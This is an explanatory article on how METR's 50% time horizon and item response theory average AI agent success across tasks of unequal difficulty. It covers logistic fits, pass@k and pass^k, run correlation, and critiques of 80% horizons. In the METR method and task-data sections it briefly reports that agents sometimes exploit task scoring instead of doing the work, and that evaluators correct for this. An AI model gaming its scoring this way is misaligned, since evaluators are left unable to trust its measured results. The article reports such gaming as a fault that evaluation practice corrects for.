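# Item response theory and the averaging of AI agent success across unequal tasks

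## The 50% time horizon and the basics of item response theory

An AI agent is an AI system together with the software that lets it take actions such as running commands, editing files and looking things up. Evaluators usually measure agents by giving them a collection of tasks and counting how many they complete. The tasks are rarely equal. Some take a skilled person a few seconds and others a full working day, and two tasks that both take a person an hour can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Any single number for an agent's capability averages over these differences and depends on how the averaging is done.

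METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures an agent's capability by its 50% time horizon. This is roughly how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics (the statistics of mental testing), measures ability on exams whose questions differ in difficulty. It estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from one table of right and wrong answers. METR's method is related but simpler, and comparing the two reveals the assumptions behind the time horizon.

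### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon using 170 tasks from three suites. The shortest 66, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to hold a password from their names. Another 97 come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take from one minute to 30 hours. For example, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes a person nine minutes, and working out the rules that convert one data file into another and scripting the conversion takes 56 minutes. The last seven are the research engineering problems of RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

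To estimate how long each task takes a human, METR hires professionals in the relevant fields, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. The geometric mean averages the logarithms of the times, so one hour and four hours give two hours, while the ordinary mean gives two and a half. METR researcher David Rein explained the choice in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026): some people take much longer than others, and their times should not dominate the estimate. For 21 HCAST tasks without usable human timings, the researchers estimated the length themselves. The fit treats every human time as exactly known, a simplification that *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) removes.

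These times are for people with no prior familiarity with the task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current figures, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. The page also warns against the common misreading that a two-hour horizon means the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

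Each agent tries each task about eight times in the 2025 paper and six times in METR's later evaluations. Every run is counted as a success or a failure. Many tasks are pass-or-fail by nature. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets a threshold. In HCAST, the threshold is the target score that the human was also trying to reach, and in RE-Bench it is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also check for runs in which the agent exploited the scoring instead of doing the task, and correct the score if necessary.

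The result, for each agent, is a long column of ones and zeros, each beside a human time. METR fits a logistic curve to it:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task of human time t, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit has to find h and β. When t equals h the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half, so h is the human time at which the predicted success rate is 50%. That is the definition of the 50% time horizon. The slope β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. On the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), the curve becomes a straight line in ln t:

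ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln h − β ln t

Solving this for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

p-horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

An agent with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8 has an 80% horizon of about 21 minutes. At p = 0.8, the bracket is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25 and the exponent is 1/β = 1.25, so the horizon is 120 × 0.25^1.25 ≈ 120 × 0.177 ≈ 21 minutes. The same curve predicts 64% success on one-hour tasks and 25% on eight-hour tasks. Each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of success by 2^(−0.8), or about 0.57.

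The ratio between the 50% and the 80% horizon is 4^(1/β), so it depends only on the slope, β. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.8 and 1. Readers need to know the base of the logarithm to interpret a published slope. A slope of 0.8 with the natural logarithm becomes 0.55 with base 2, although the curve is the same. The 99% horizon of the example agent is 23 seconds, more than eight doublings below its 50% horizon. METR does not report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could shift the result.

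The fit is an ordinary logistic regression with a weight for each task. METR groups similar tasks, such as making crosswords of different sizes, into families. It gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that large families do not dominate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests alternatives to the standard fit.

In logistic regression, the estimates of h and β depend on an agent's results only through the weighted number of successes and the weighted sum of ln t over the successful runs. For example, if a suite contains two one-hour tasks of equal weight, with eight runs at each, an agent that passes all eight runs of one task and none of the other gets exactly the same horizon as an agent that passes four runs of each, provided their other results are the same.

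METR's error bars do reflect such patterns. Kwa and colleagues compute the error bars with a hierarchical bootstrap. They draw 10,000 artificial data sets by resampling first the task families, then the tasks, then the runs, and look at how much the estimates vary. If success depends mostly on which tasks are in the suite, the horizon varies a lot between draws and the interval is wide.

### Item response theory

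The obvious way to score a mathematics exam is by the share of questions each pupil gets right. This works well enough within one class sitting the same exam, but not across different exams, because 60% on a hard exam and 60% on an easy one are different achievements. Item response theory instead gives each pupil an ability θ and each question, or "item", a separate difficulty b on the same scale, and uses both to predict the chance of a right answer.

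The simplest version is the Rasch model, after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

p = σ(θ − b)

A pupil whose ability θ equals a question's difficulty b has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A pupil of ability 1 gets a question of difficulty 0 right 73% of the time and a question of difficulty 2 right 27% of the time. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding the same constant to every θ and every b changes no prediction, and the zero of the scale is a convention.

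Plain averaging also does the least damage under the Rasch model. If the model holds and everyone answers the same questions, the number of right answers contains all the information in the test about a pupil's ability. Two pupils who score 14 out of 20 get the same estimate of θ, whichever 14 questions they got right.

The two-parameter model drops the assumption that all questions separate strong from weak pupils equally sharply. Each question gets its own slope a, which psychometricians call its discrimination:

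p = σ(a(θ − b))

Two questions can have the same difficulty, say 0, but different slopes, say 2 and 0.5. A pupil of ability 1 then has an 88% chance of answering the steep question correctly and a 62% chance on the shallow one. For a pupil of ability −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. The steep question is easier than the shallow one for the strong pupil but harder for the weak one, which cannot happen in the Rasch model. The number of right answers is also no longer enough to estimate ability, because steeper questions count for more in the estimate. A three-parameter model adds the chance of a lucky guess, for multiple-choice tests.

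In all these versions, the statistician starts with only the table of answers. They have to estimate the questions' difficulty and the pupils' ability together, because a question counts as difficult when pupils who do well on other questions get it wrong, and a pupil counts as able when they answer difficult questions correctly.

Item response theory rests on three standard assumptions. The first is that all the answers depend on a single ability, θ. An exam full of long word problems violates this if some pupils calculate well but read badly, because one θ cannot describe them. The second is that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, so the answer to one question gives no further information about the answer to another. Two questions about the same diagram violate this, because a pupil who misreads the diagram gets both wrong. The third is that a question's difficulty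 and slope are the same for all test-takers. A probability question about card games may be easier for pupils who play cards than for equally able pupils who do not, which psychometricians call differential item functioning.

### METR's method as an item response model

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues compare their formula with the two-parameter model. In their version, ability θ becomes ln h, the logarithm of the agent's time horizon. Difficulty b becomes ln t, the logarithm of the human time, so the fit no longer estimates difficulty from the agents' results. The slope belongs to the agent instead of the task, so it is the same for every task an agent attempts. They also leave out the guessing term. Some SWAA tasks are multiple-choice, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly, but this affects only the horizons of the very early systems GPT-2 and GPT-3.

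| | Rasch model | Two-parameter model | METR's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | one per agent, estimated | one per agent, estimated | ln h, estimated |
| Difficulty | one per task, estimated | one per task, estimated | ln t, fixed in advance |
| Slope | one for all tasks | one per task | one per agent |
| Free parameters for 12 agents and 170 tasks | 181 | 350 | 24 |

The bottom row covers one of METR's reasons for the simplification. There are far more tasks than agents, so fitting a slope for each agent requires far fewer parameters than fitting one for each task. Another reason is that METR can compute each agent's horizon separately. A full item response model estimates everything jointly, so a new agent's results shift the estimated difficulties, and with them the scores of all earlier agents. The last reason is that the fit gives h in minutes, while an ability of 1.7 means nothing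 by itself and must be converted into a length of time.

The paper names one drawback, the loss of item response theory's tools for designing tests, above all the Fisher information of an item, which measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of ability. A larger drawback is that METR's formula fixes a task's difficulty by its human time, so it predicts the same success rate for all tasks of one length, even if some are harder or easier for agents than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues report that tasks with the same human time "vary widely in difficulty for models", and that a suite that happens to contain easy tasks therefore raises every agent's horizon. For this reason, they trust the trend across agents, a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, more than any single agent's horizon.

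If a one-hour task is unusually hard for agents, all eight runs at it tend to fail together, which affects the independence assumption. A full item response model gives the task a high b, after which the runs may well be independent. In METR's formula, the task's difficulty stays at ln 60, so the fitted curve does not account for the correlation between runs. Results on tasks from the same family can also be correlated. The bootstrap widens the error bars to allow for both correlations but does not change the curve.

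The formula also makes the other two assumptions. It gives each agent a single h for cybersecurity, machine learning and general software work. And because ln t is the same for all agents, the formula ranks the difficulty of tasks by their human times for every agent.

When each agent has its own slope, the ranking of agents can depend on the chosen success rate, a counterpart to the case of the two exam questions above. Suppose the earlier agent, with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, is compared to another with h = 60 minutes and β = 1.6. The first is twice as capable by the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon is 21 minutes, while the second's is 25. Their curves cross at 30 minutes, where both succeed 75% of the time. The second agent does better on shorter tasks and the first on longer ones. If the agents shared a slope, their ranking would be the same at every success rate.

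Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Rein why human time should be used to measure difficulty. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes most people a couple of minutes, and solving a simple differential equation takes about as long for those who know how, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Benchmarks of questions that few people can answer already exist, and AI systems that do well on them still struggle with simple errands such as booking a flight. His intuition was that length, with expertise held at a reasonable level, may come closer to the number of actions a task requires, but he considered the matter open. His reply explains why METR prefers length but does not show that equally long tasks are equally hard for agents. Researchers can test this by using an item response model to estimate difficulties from the agents' own results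 and comparing them with the human times.

### The task data

METR has published the run data for two versions of its suite. Version 1.0 is the set of 170 tasks from 2025. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks. To create it, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily exploit the task.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
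|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of these, with measured human times | 6 | 5 |
| AI systems with a horizon at release | 33 | 14 |

The long tasks are the main weakness in these data for anyone who reanalyses them. They determine the horizons of the strongest agents, but the human times for 26 of the 31 are only estimates. The new suite has more long tasks than the old one, which helped narrow the uncertainty. The upper confidence limit for the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

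The change of suite also shows how much a horizon depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from November 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but it attributes most of the differences to the new tasks and random noise. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, so the two versions do not contradict each other, but a different selection of tasks can change a single agent's horizon by a factor of 1.5 or 2.

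By 2026 the task suite was too easy to measure the best agents reliably. Since May, METR's page of current figures has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Fisher information explains why the suite's many shorter tasks do little to improve these measurements. If the slope β is known, one run gives information β²p(1 − p) about ln h, which is greatest when the agent's chance of success, p, is 50%. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, a run at a one-minute task gives about a sixtieth as much information as a run at a 16-hour task.

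METR's next revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public AI systems on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some of these require human judgement to score. For example, METR's researchers rated AI-designed evaluations and found none of them useful.

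## What a 50% success rate says about repeated attempts

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 one-hour tasks many times. Agent A solves 50 of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 50, while agent B has an even chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both succeed in half of their runs, so METR's fit does not distinguish between them. Retrying a task that agent A has failed wastes money, but agent A will always solve a task that it has solved once. Agent B will solve nearly any task within a few attempts, which helps if someone can recognise a correct result, but its work on every task needs checking.

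Two measures capture the difference. For k runs at the same task, pass@k is the probability that at least one succeeds and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

The figure for a whole suite is the average over its tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 50% | 50% |
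| pass@2 | 50% | 75% |
| pass^2 | 50% | 25% |
| pass@8 | 50% | 99.6% |
| pass^8 | 50% | 0.4% |

Every other agent with an average of 50% falls between these two. For an average success rate μ, pass^k can be anywhere from μ^k to μ, and pass@k anywhere from μ to 1 − (1 − μ)^k. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) accordingly treats pass@k as an optimistic bound on what an agent can do and pass^k as a pessimistic one.

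Real agents differ in the same way. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Opus each attempted 25 tasks eight times. Gemini solved 19 tasks in some attempts but not all, and never solved the other six. Opus solved six tasks every time, 11 sometimes and eight never. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8 by only two tasks (76% to 68%), while Opus leads on pass^8 by six (24% to 0%).

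Evaluators have to estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If c of N runs at a task succeed, the standard estimate of pass^k is the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in eight runs, six of the 28 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 21%. Squaring the observed success rate would give 25%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because chance fluctuations in the observed rate inflate its powers. The paper also points out that evaluators have to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising a suite's overall success rate to the eighth power would give agent A a pass^8 of 0.4% instead of 50%.

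Their own data show that a rising average can hide what has improved. They tested a version of Qwen on about 500 business tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Training raised the average success rate in all five business areas, by 4 to 15 percentage points. At pass@5 the difference was no longer statistically significant, and at pass@20 it had almost vanished. The training seems mainly to have made the agent more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

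### Run correlation

A single number can locate an agent between A and B. Pick a task at random and let the agent attempt it once, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of that score is μ(1 − μ), and it splits into two parts:

μ(1 − μ) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance within a task, which comes from luck on the individual run. Var(p) is the variance between tasks, which comes from differences in their success rates. For agent A all of the variance lies between tasks, and for agent B all of it lies within them. The run correlation is the share that lies between tasks:

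ρ = Var(p) / (μ(1 − μ))

The correlation ρ is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. If the agent attempts the randomly chosen task twice, ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two scores. Together with μ, it determines pass^2, which equals μ² + ρμ(1 − μ). For larger k, pass^k depends on the whole distribution of success rates, not only on μ and ρ.

A two-hour horizon could mean that an agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, or that it has a 50% chance at each one. METR says on its page of current figures that the truth is in between. Its example is an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, this agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

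Suppose the GPT-5 agent has a 50% chance at each task in the mixed third. Then μ is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25. Only the mixed third contributes variance within tasks, which averages 0.25/3, or about 0.083, across all tasks. The remaining 0.167 lies between tasks, so ρ is 0.167/0.25, or about 0.67, which puts the agent closer to agent A than to agent B. Its pass^8 is about 0.33, compared with 0.004 if every run had an independent 50% chance of success. Its pass@8 is about 0.67, so about a third of the tasks would still be unsolved after eight attempts.

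Any other success rates in the mixed third would make ρ higher than 0.67. But some tasks in the "always" and "never" groups probably have success rates below 100% or above zero, which would make the true correlation lower. For example, an agent with a 90% chance at a task passes all six of METR's runs more than half the time.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured run correlation much more precisely, under its older name, intraclass correlation. Most agents were run 64 times on each question. The questions came from GAIA, which tests general assistants on problems that require web browsing and other tools, and from FRAMES, which requires agents to combine facts from several documents. The correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across GAIA's three difficulty levels and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES. The value derived from METR's example falls within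 both ranges.

Their data also show why a few runs are not enough. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.43 with two runs per question and fell to 0.30 with 64. They calculate the variance between questions from observed success rates, which differ by chance when there are few runs, even where the true rates are equal.

Mustahsan and colleagues read a low correlation between runs as a sign of an erratic agent, and a value below 0.5 as poor reliability. This can mislead when an agent fails at nearly everything, because the correlation measures agreement beyond what the average success rate already produces. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with a correlation of 0.30, and GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time with a correlation of 0.63. Two runs at the same question give different results with probability 2(1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ), where ρ is the correlation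 and μ is the average success rate. That probability is 9% for GPT-4o and 18% for GPT-5, so GPT-4o was more repeatable despite its lower correlation, because it almost always failed.

### More runs or more tasks

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know an agent's success rate on two-hour tasks in general and has M of them, each attempted K times. If the tasks are a random sample, the variance of the measured average is

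μ(1 − μ)/M × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Adding tasks shrinks the whole expression, while adding runs per task shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/K and leaves ρ unchanged. K runs at one task carry as much information about the average as K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ) runs at separate tasks. With ρ at 0.67, six runs at one task are equivalent to about 1.4 runs at separate tasks, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.5.

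If an agent's true average success rate is 50%, running it once on each of 30 tasks estimates that rate with a standard error of 9.1 percentage points. Running it six times on each task reduces the standard error to 7.8 points. Using the same 180 runs on 180 different tasks would reduce it to 3.7 points.

An evaluator who ignores the correlation will also publish error bars that are too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct standard error of the average was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points. METR's bootstrap avoids this mistake.

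Mustahsan and colleagues recommend using a fixed number of runs to cover more tasks rather than to repeat each task more often. If the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. That ratio corresponds to a run correlation of 0.83, which is higher than any they measured. The advice also holds when the variances are equal, a correlation of 0.5, where the standard error is still 65% lower.

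Their calculation assumes that a run on a new task costs the same as a run on an old one. In a suite like METR's, a run on a new task costs more, because someone has to write and check the task and pay skilled people to attempt it. New tasks may also overlap with old ones. METR's suite has about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, and another task from an existing family adds less information than one from a new family.

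Repeated runs are still the better choice for some purposes. A company that wants an agent for the same 30 jobs every week does not need to generalise to other jobs, so differences between tasks add no uncertainty, and enough runs can make the error as small as the company wants. When two agents attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores, which removes part of the variation between tasks from the comparison. With only one run per task, agents A and B produce the same kind of data. Estimating run correlation takes at least two runs per task, and estimating pass^8 directly takes eight.

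### Correlation once difficulty is known

The value of 0.67 applies to tasks that take humans a similar amount of time. It is partly due to some of these tasks being harder than others for every agent, which an item response model captures in its task difficulties. An agent's runs on the same task may still agree more than the model predicts. For example, two agents may have equal ability, but only one may know an obscure file format that a task requires. That agent then succeeds every time and the other fails every time, even though the model predicts a 50% success rate for both.

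Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, allow for this remaining correlation with a beta-binomial model. An ordinary item response model treats the runs as independent tosses of a coin whose bias is the predicted success rate, here called q. In the beta-binomial model, q is only the average for agents of that ability at tasks of that difficulty. The actual success rate p of one agent at one task comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the numbers between 0 and 1:

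p ~ Beta(qφ, (1 − q)φ), where φ = (1 − r)/r

Each run then succeeds independently with probability p. r is the correlation between two runs of the same agent at the same task once ability and difficulty are known. When r is close to 0, p stays close to q and the model reduces to the ordinary one. When r is close to 1, p is nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the agent behaves like agent A.

If the predicted success rate is 50% and r = 1/3, then φ is 2 and the distribution is flat, so the agent's actual success rate at the task is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In eight runs, every number of successes from zero to eight is equally likely, so pass^8 is 1/9, or 11%. With r = 0.1, pass^8 is 2.3%, still about six times the 0.4% that independent runs would give.

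The two kinds of correlation fit together in a simple formula. Let d be the share of μ(1 − μ) that comes from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same human time. Then

ρ = d + (1 − d)r

A run correlation of 0.67 could arise with d = 0.67 and r = 0, in which case difficulty explains all of it, or with d = 0.5 and r = 1/3. However many runs one agent makes, we need other agents' results to distinguish these cases. If the other agents fail at the same tasks, the tasks are hard, and if they succeed, the trouble is specific to the first agent.

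Nguyen and Fithian therefore fit their model to 26 AI systems at once, together with a curve relating human time to difficulty. For simplicity, they use the same value of r for all agents and tasks, although some agents may be more erratic than others. Including r in the fit reduces the influence of agents with many runs at a task, because those runs largely repeat the same information.

### Agreement between runs in METR's data

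Nguyen and Fithian also checked how often all of an agent's runs at a task had the same result. They fitted a logistic curve in human time, much like METR's, and calculated that about 60% of the sets of runs should be unanimous if all runs were independent. In METR's data, 83% were unanimous.

The prediction is as high as 60% because most tasks in the suite are much too easy or much too hard for any given agent. Six independent runs all agree 74% of the time when the success rate is 95%, but only 3% of the time when it is 50%. The excess over the prediction is strong evidence that runs are not independent given human time. But we can't tell from the excess how much of the agreement remains once difficulty is known, because differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could account for all of the excess.

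Another measure of the agreement is the four-run horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at it in all four of four runs. *The reliability gap*, a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, fits curves for this to METR's data. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), the four-run horizon is on average 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary one in version 1.0 of the data and 2.39 times shorter in version 1.1.

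These ratios lie between two extremes. If every agent behaved like agent A, the two horizons would be equal. If runs were independent given human time, an agent would have an even chance of four successes in a row only at a task length where a single run succeeds 84% of the time. For slopes between 0.8 and 1, METR's formula puts that length at one-eighth to one-fifth of the 50% horizon. The split for GPT-5 also suggests that the agents lie between these extremes.

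The example agent of the previous section has a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.8, so a ratio of 2.35 would give it a four-run horizon of about 51 minutes. Its single runs succeed 66% of the time at that length. If runs were independent, all four would succeed 20% of the time, but the ratio implies 50%. Someone who assumed independence when computing reliability from the published curve would therefore underestimate the chance of repeated success and overestimate how much retries help.

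Runs might agree for reasons unrelated to the task. Evaluators often launch several runs together in a batch, and a server fault or nearly deterministic text generation could give all of them the same result. Zhao tested for this by comparing pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches. The estimated extra correlation within batches was −0.04 in version 1.1 and 0.01 in version 1.0, and both confidence intervals included zero. However, the test is weak, and it detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 in only 5% to 13% of simulations. A large batch effect is unlikely across all agents together, but a moderate one remains possible.

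### Consistency in the Princeton reliability study

If agents became more like agent A as they improved, a higher average would bring more dependable behaviour. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, tracked consistency across 15 AI systems released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each system attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA and 26 tasks from τ-bench five times. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and its creators introduced pass^k. The study left out 24 other τ-bench tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

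Their measure of outcome consistency gives each task a score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed success rate, and averages the scores over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the results agree, 0.36 if one differs from the rest and 0.04 if the split is three to two. This formula is from the paper's final version. An error in the preprint gave every task without unanimous results a score of zero, so the preprint's figures are not comparable with the final ones.

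On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. As a baseline, an agent like B, with an even chance at every task, would average 0.2 over five runs, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. An agent can also score high by failing consistently, since the score, 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), reflects the variance within tasks without relating it to the average success rate. The agent with the lowest accuracy on the leaderboard, 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with an accuracy of 50.3% has the lowest score, 0.55. An agent with a 16.7% chance at every task would average about 0.56 over five runs.

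Rabanser and colleagues conclude that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But their overall reliability score covers more than agreement between runs. It includes how well agents judge their own chances of success and how they cope with faults and rephrased instructions, and outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it.

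The results for outcome consistency were similar. The newest systems did not reliably improve on it across both benchmarks, and smaller systems often matched or beat larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger systems have more ways to approach a task, so they vary more from run to run. Some of the pattern may instead come from the measure, since a weak agent that fails the same tasks every time scores well.

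The study used one set of supporting software per benchmark and turned off random sampling in text generation where the provider allowed it. Agents running with random sampling on may well be less consistent than these scores suggest.

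## Tasks of equal human time that differ in difficulty

A skilled person might take an hour to write a small script with clear tests, and also an hour to fix a fault in a large system that gives no feedback on whether a fix is working. A task's residual difficulty is how much harder or easier it is for agents than its human time predicts, and METR's formula has no term for it.

Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks of equal human time, agents did worse on the messier ones. The logarithm of human time still accounts for about 80% of the variation in tasks' average success rates. But the times span a factor of about 100,000, and a range that wide can explain most of the variation even if tasks of equal human time differ widely in difficulty.

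### Moss's model of difficulty

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, measured how far apart they are. The post, on the forum LessWrong, mainly compares growth curves for forecasting, but it rests on a model of task difficulty that matters in its own right. Moss fitted a Bayesian version of the two-parameter model to version 1.1 of METR's data. In it, a task's difficulty b depends on its human time t:

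b = u + v ln t + ε

Difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of t, and ε is the task's residual difficulty. Moss estimated u, v and the spread of ε together with the agents' abilities and the tasks' slopes.

The standard deviation of ε was 1.51. A task with human time t and residual ε is as hard as an ordinary task with human time t × e^(ε/v). A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is therefore as hard as a task about 4.7 times longer, and a task two standard deviations harder is as hard as one about 23 times longer. If ε is normally distributed, about two-thirds of one-hour tasks fall within one standard deviation of the mean, which makes them as hard as ordinary tasks of between 13 minutes and 4.7 hours. About a sixth would be harder still.

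Moss plotted the residuals to check the straight line and found little curvature, apart from a cluster of unexpectedly easy tasks at the short end. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits a two-parameter model to several benchmarks to predict human times from AI results, also found a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, so the line is only an approximation. Their model also needs a residual term around its curve.

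### Typical and marginal success rates

When tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "the success rate on one-hour tasks" can mean two things. The typical success rate is the rate on a one-hour task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal success rate is the average over all one-hour tasks, easy and hard. The two rates differ because the logistic curve is not a straight line.

Suppose an agent's log-odds of success at an ordinary task of some length are η. At a task of the same length whose residual difficulty lowers the log-odds by w, its success rate is σ(η − w). The typical rate is σ(η), and the marginal rate is the average of σ(η − w) over w. Let s be the standard deviation of w, which is the spread of residual difficulty multiplied by the slope to convert it to log-odds.

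At 50%, η is zero and the two rates agree. In a normal distribution, a task that is harder by some amount is as likely as one that is easier by the same amount. The success rates on two such tasks add up to 1, so their average is one half.

Harder and easier tasks no longer cancel out when the agent's success rate on an ordinary task is 80%. If the log-odds of success are lower by 2 on a harder task and higher by 2 on an easier one, the agent succeeds at the harder task 35% of the time and at the easier one 97% of the time, and these two rates average 66%. The harder task's rate is 45 percentage points below the ordinary task's, while the easier task's is only 17 points above it, because no success rate can exceed 100%. When the ordinary task's success rate is below 50%, the effect reverses, and the easier tasks pull the average up.

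The average over a normal distribution has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic function σ(x) is close to Φ(cx), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c = 16√3/(15π), or about 0.588. Φ(c(η − w)) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is below cη − cw. Averaging over w therefore gives the probability that Z + cw is below cη. Since Z + cw is itself normal, with variance 1 + c²s², that probability is Φ(cη/√(1 + c²s²)). Changing back to the logistic function, with c² ≈ 0.346, gives

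marginal success rate ≈ σ(η/√(1 + 0.346s²))

The marginal curve is therefore roughly logistic too and crosses 50% at the same human time, but its slope is smaller by a factor of √(1 + 0.346s²). The formula is standard in medical statistics, where it applies to patients who share a hospital. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues found that it worked well in simulations (*A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, 2015).

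Suppose that each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds at an ordinary task by 1, and that s = 2. A success rate of 80% requires log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39. An ordinary task reaches that when it is 1.39 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon h, so the typical 80% horizon is about h/2.6. The spread in difficulty divides the slope by √(1 + 0.346 × 4), or about 1.54, so the marginal 80% horizon is 1.39 × 1.54 ≈ 2.14 doublings below h, or about h/4.4. Averaging numerically instead of using this approximation gives h/4.7. If h is four hours, the typical 80% horizon is about 92 minutes and the marginal one is a little under an hour.

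| Human time | Typical success rate | Marginal success rate |
|---|---|---|
| h/16 | 98% | 93% |
| h/4 | 88% | 78% |
| h/2 | 73% | 65% |
| h | 50% | 50% |
| 2h | 27% | 35% |
| 4h | 12% | 22% |
| 16h | 2% | 7% |

The lower rows matter to anyone worried about what an agent might occasionally manage to do. On tasks 16 times longer than its horizon, this agent succeeds 7% of the time, more than three times the typical rate, because some of those tasks are easy for their length.

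The same spread in difficulty makes repeated runs on a task more likely to agree. With s = 2, differences in difficulty account for 39% of the variance in single-run scores at human time h. METR's GPT-5 example implies a correlation of 0.67 between runs. If difficulty explained all of that correlation, s would be about 4.5. If difficulty explained half of the variance in scores and the rest of the correlation was specific to the agent, s would be about 2.7. Across these two values of s, the slope of the typical curve would be 1.9 to 2.8 times that of the marginal curve.

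### The claim that METR's 80% horizons are ten times too long

Moss used the distinction to argue that METR greatly overstates what agents can do reliably. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. Predicting success on a random task of a given length requires the marginal rate, and the hard tasks make the marginal 80% horizon much shorter than the typical one. METR treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard, so in Moss's view its curve describes a task of typical difficulty. If so, METR's 80% horizons are too long by about the ratio of the typical to the marginal horizon, which Moss put at roughly ten.

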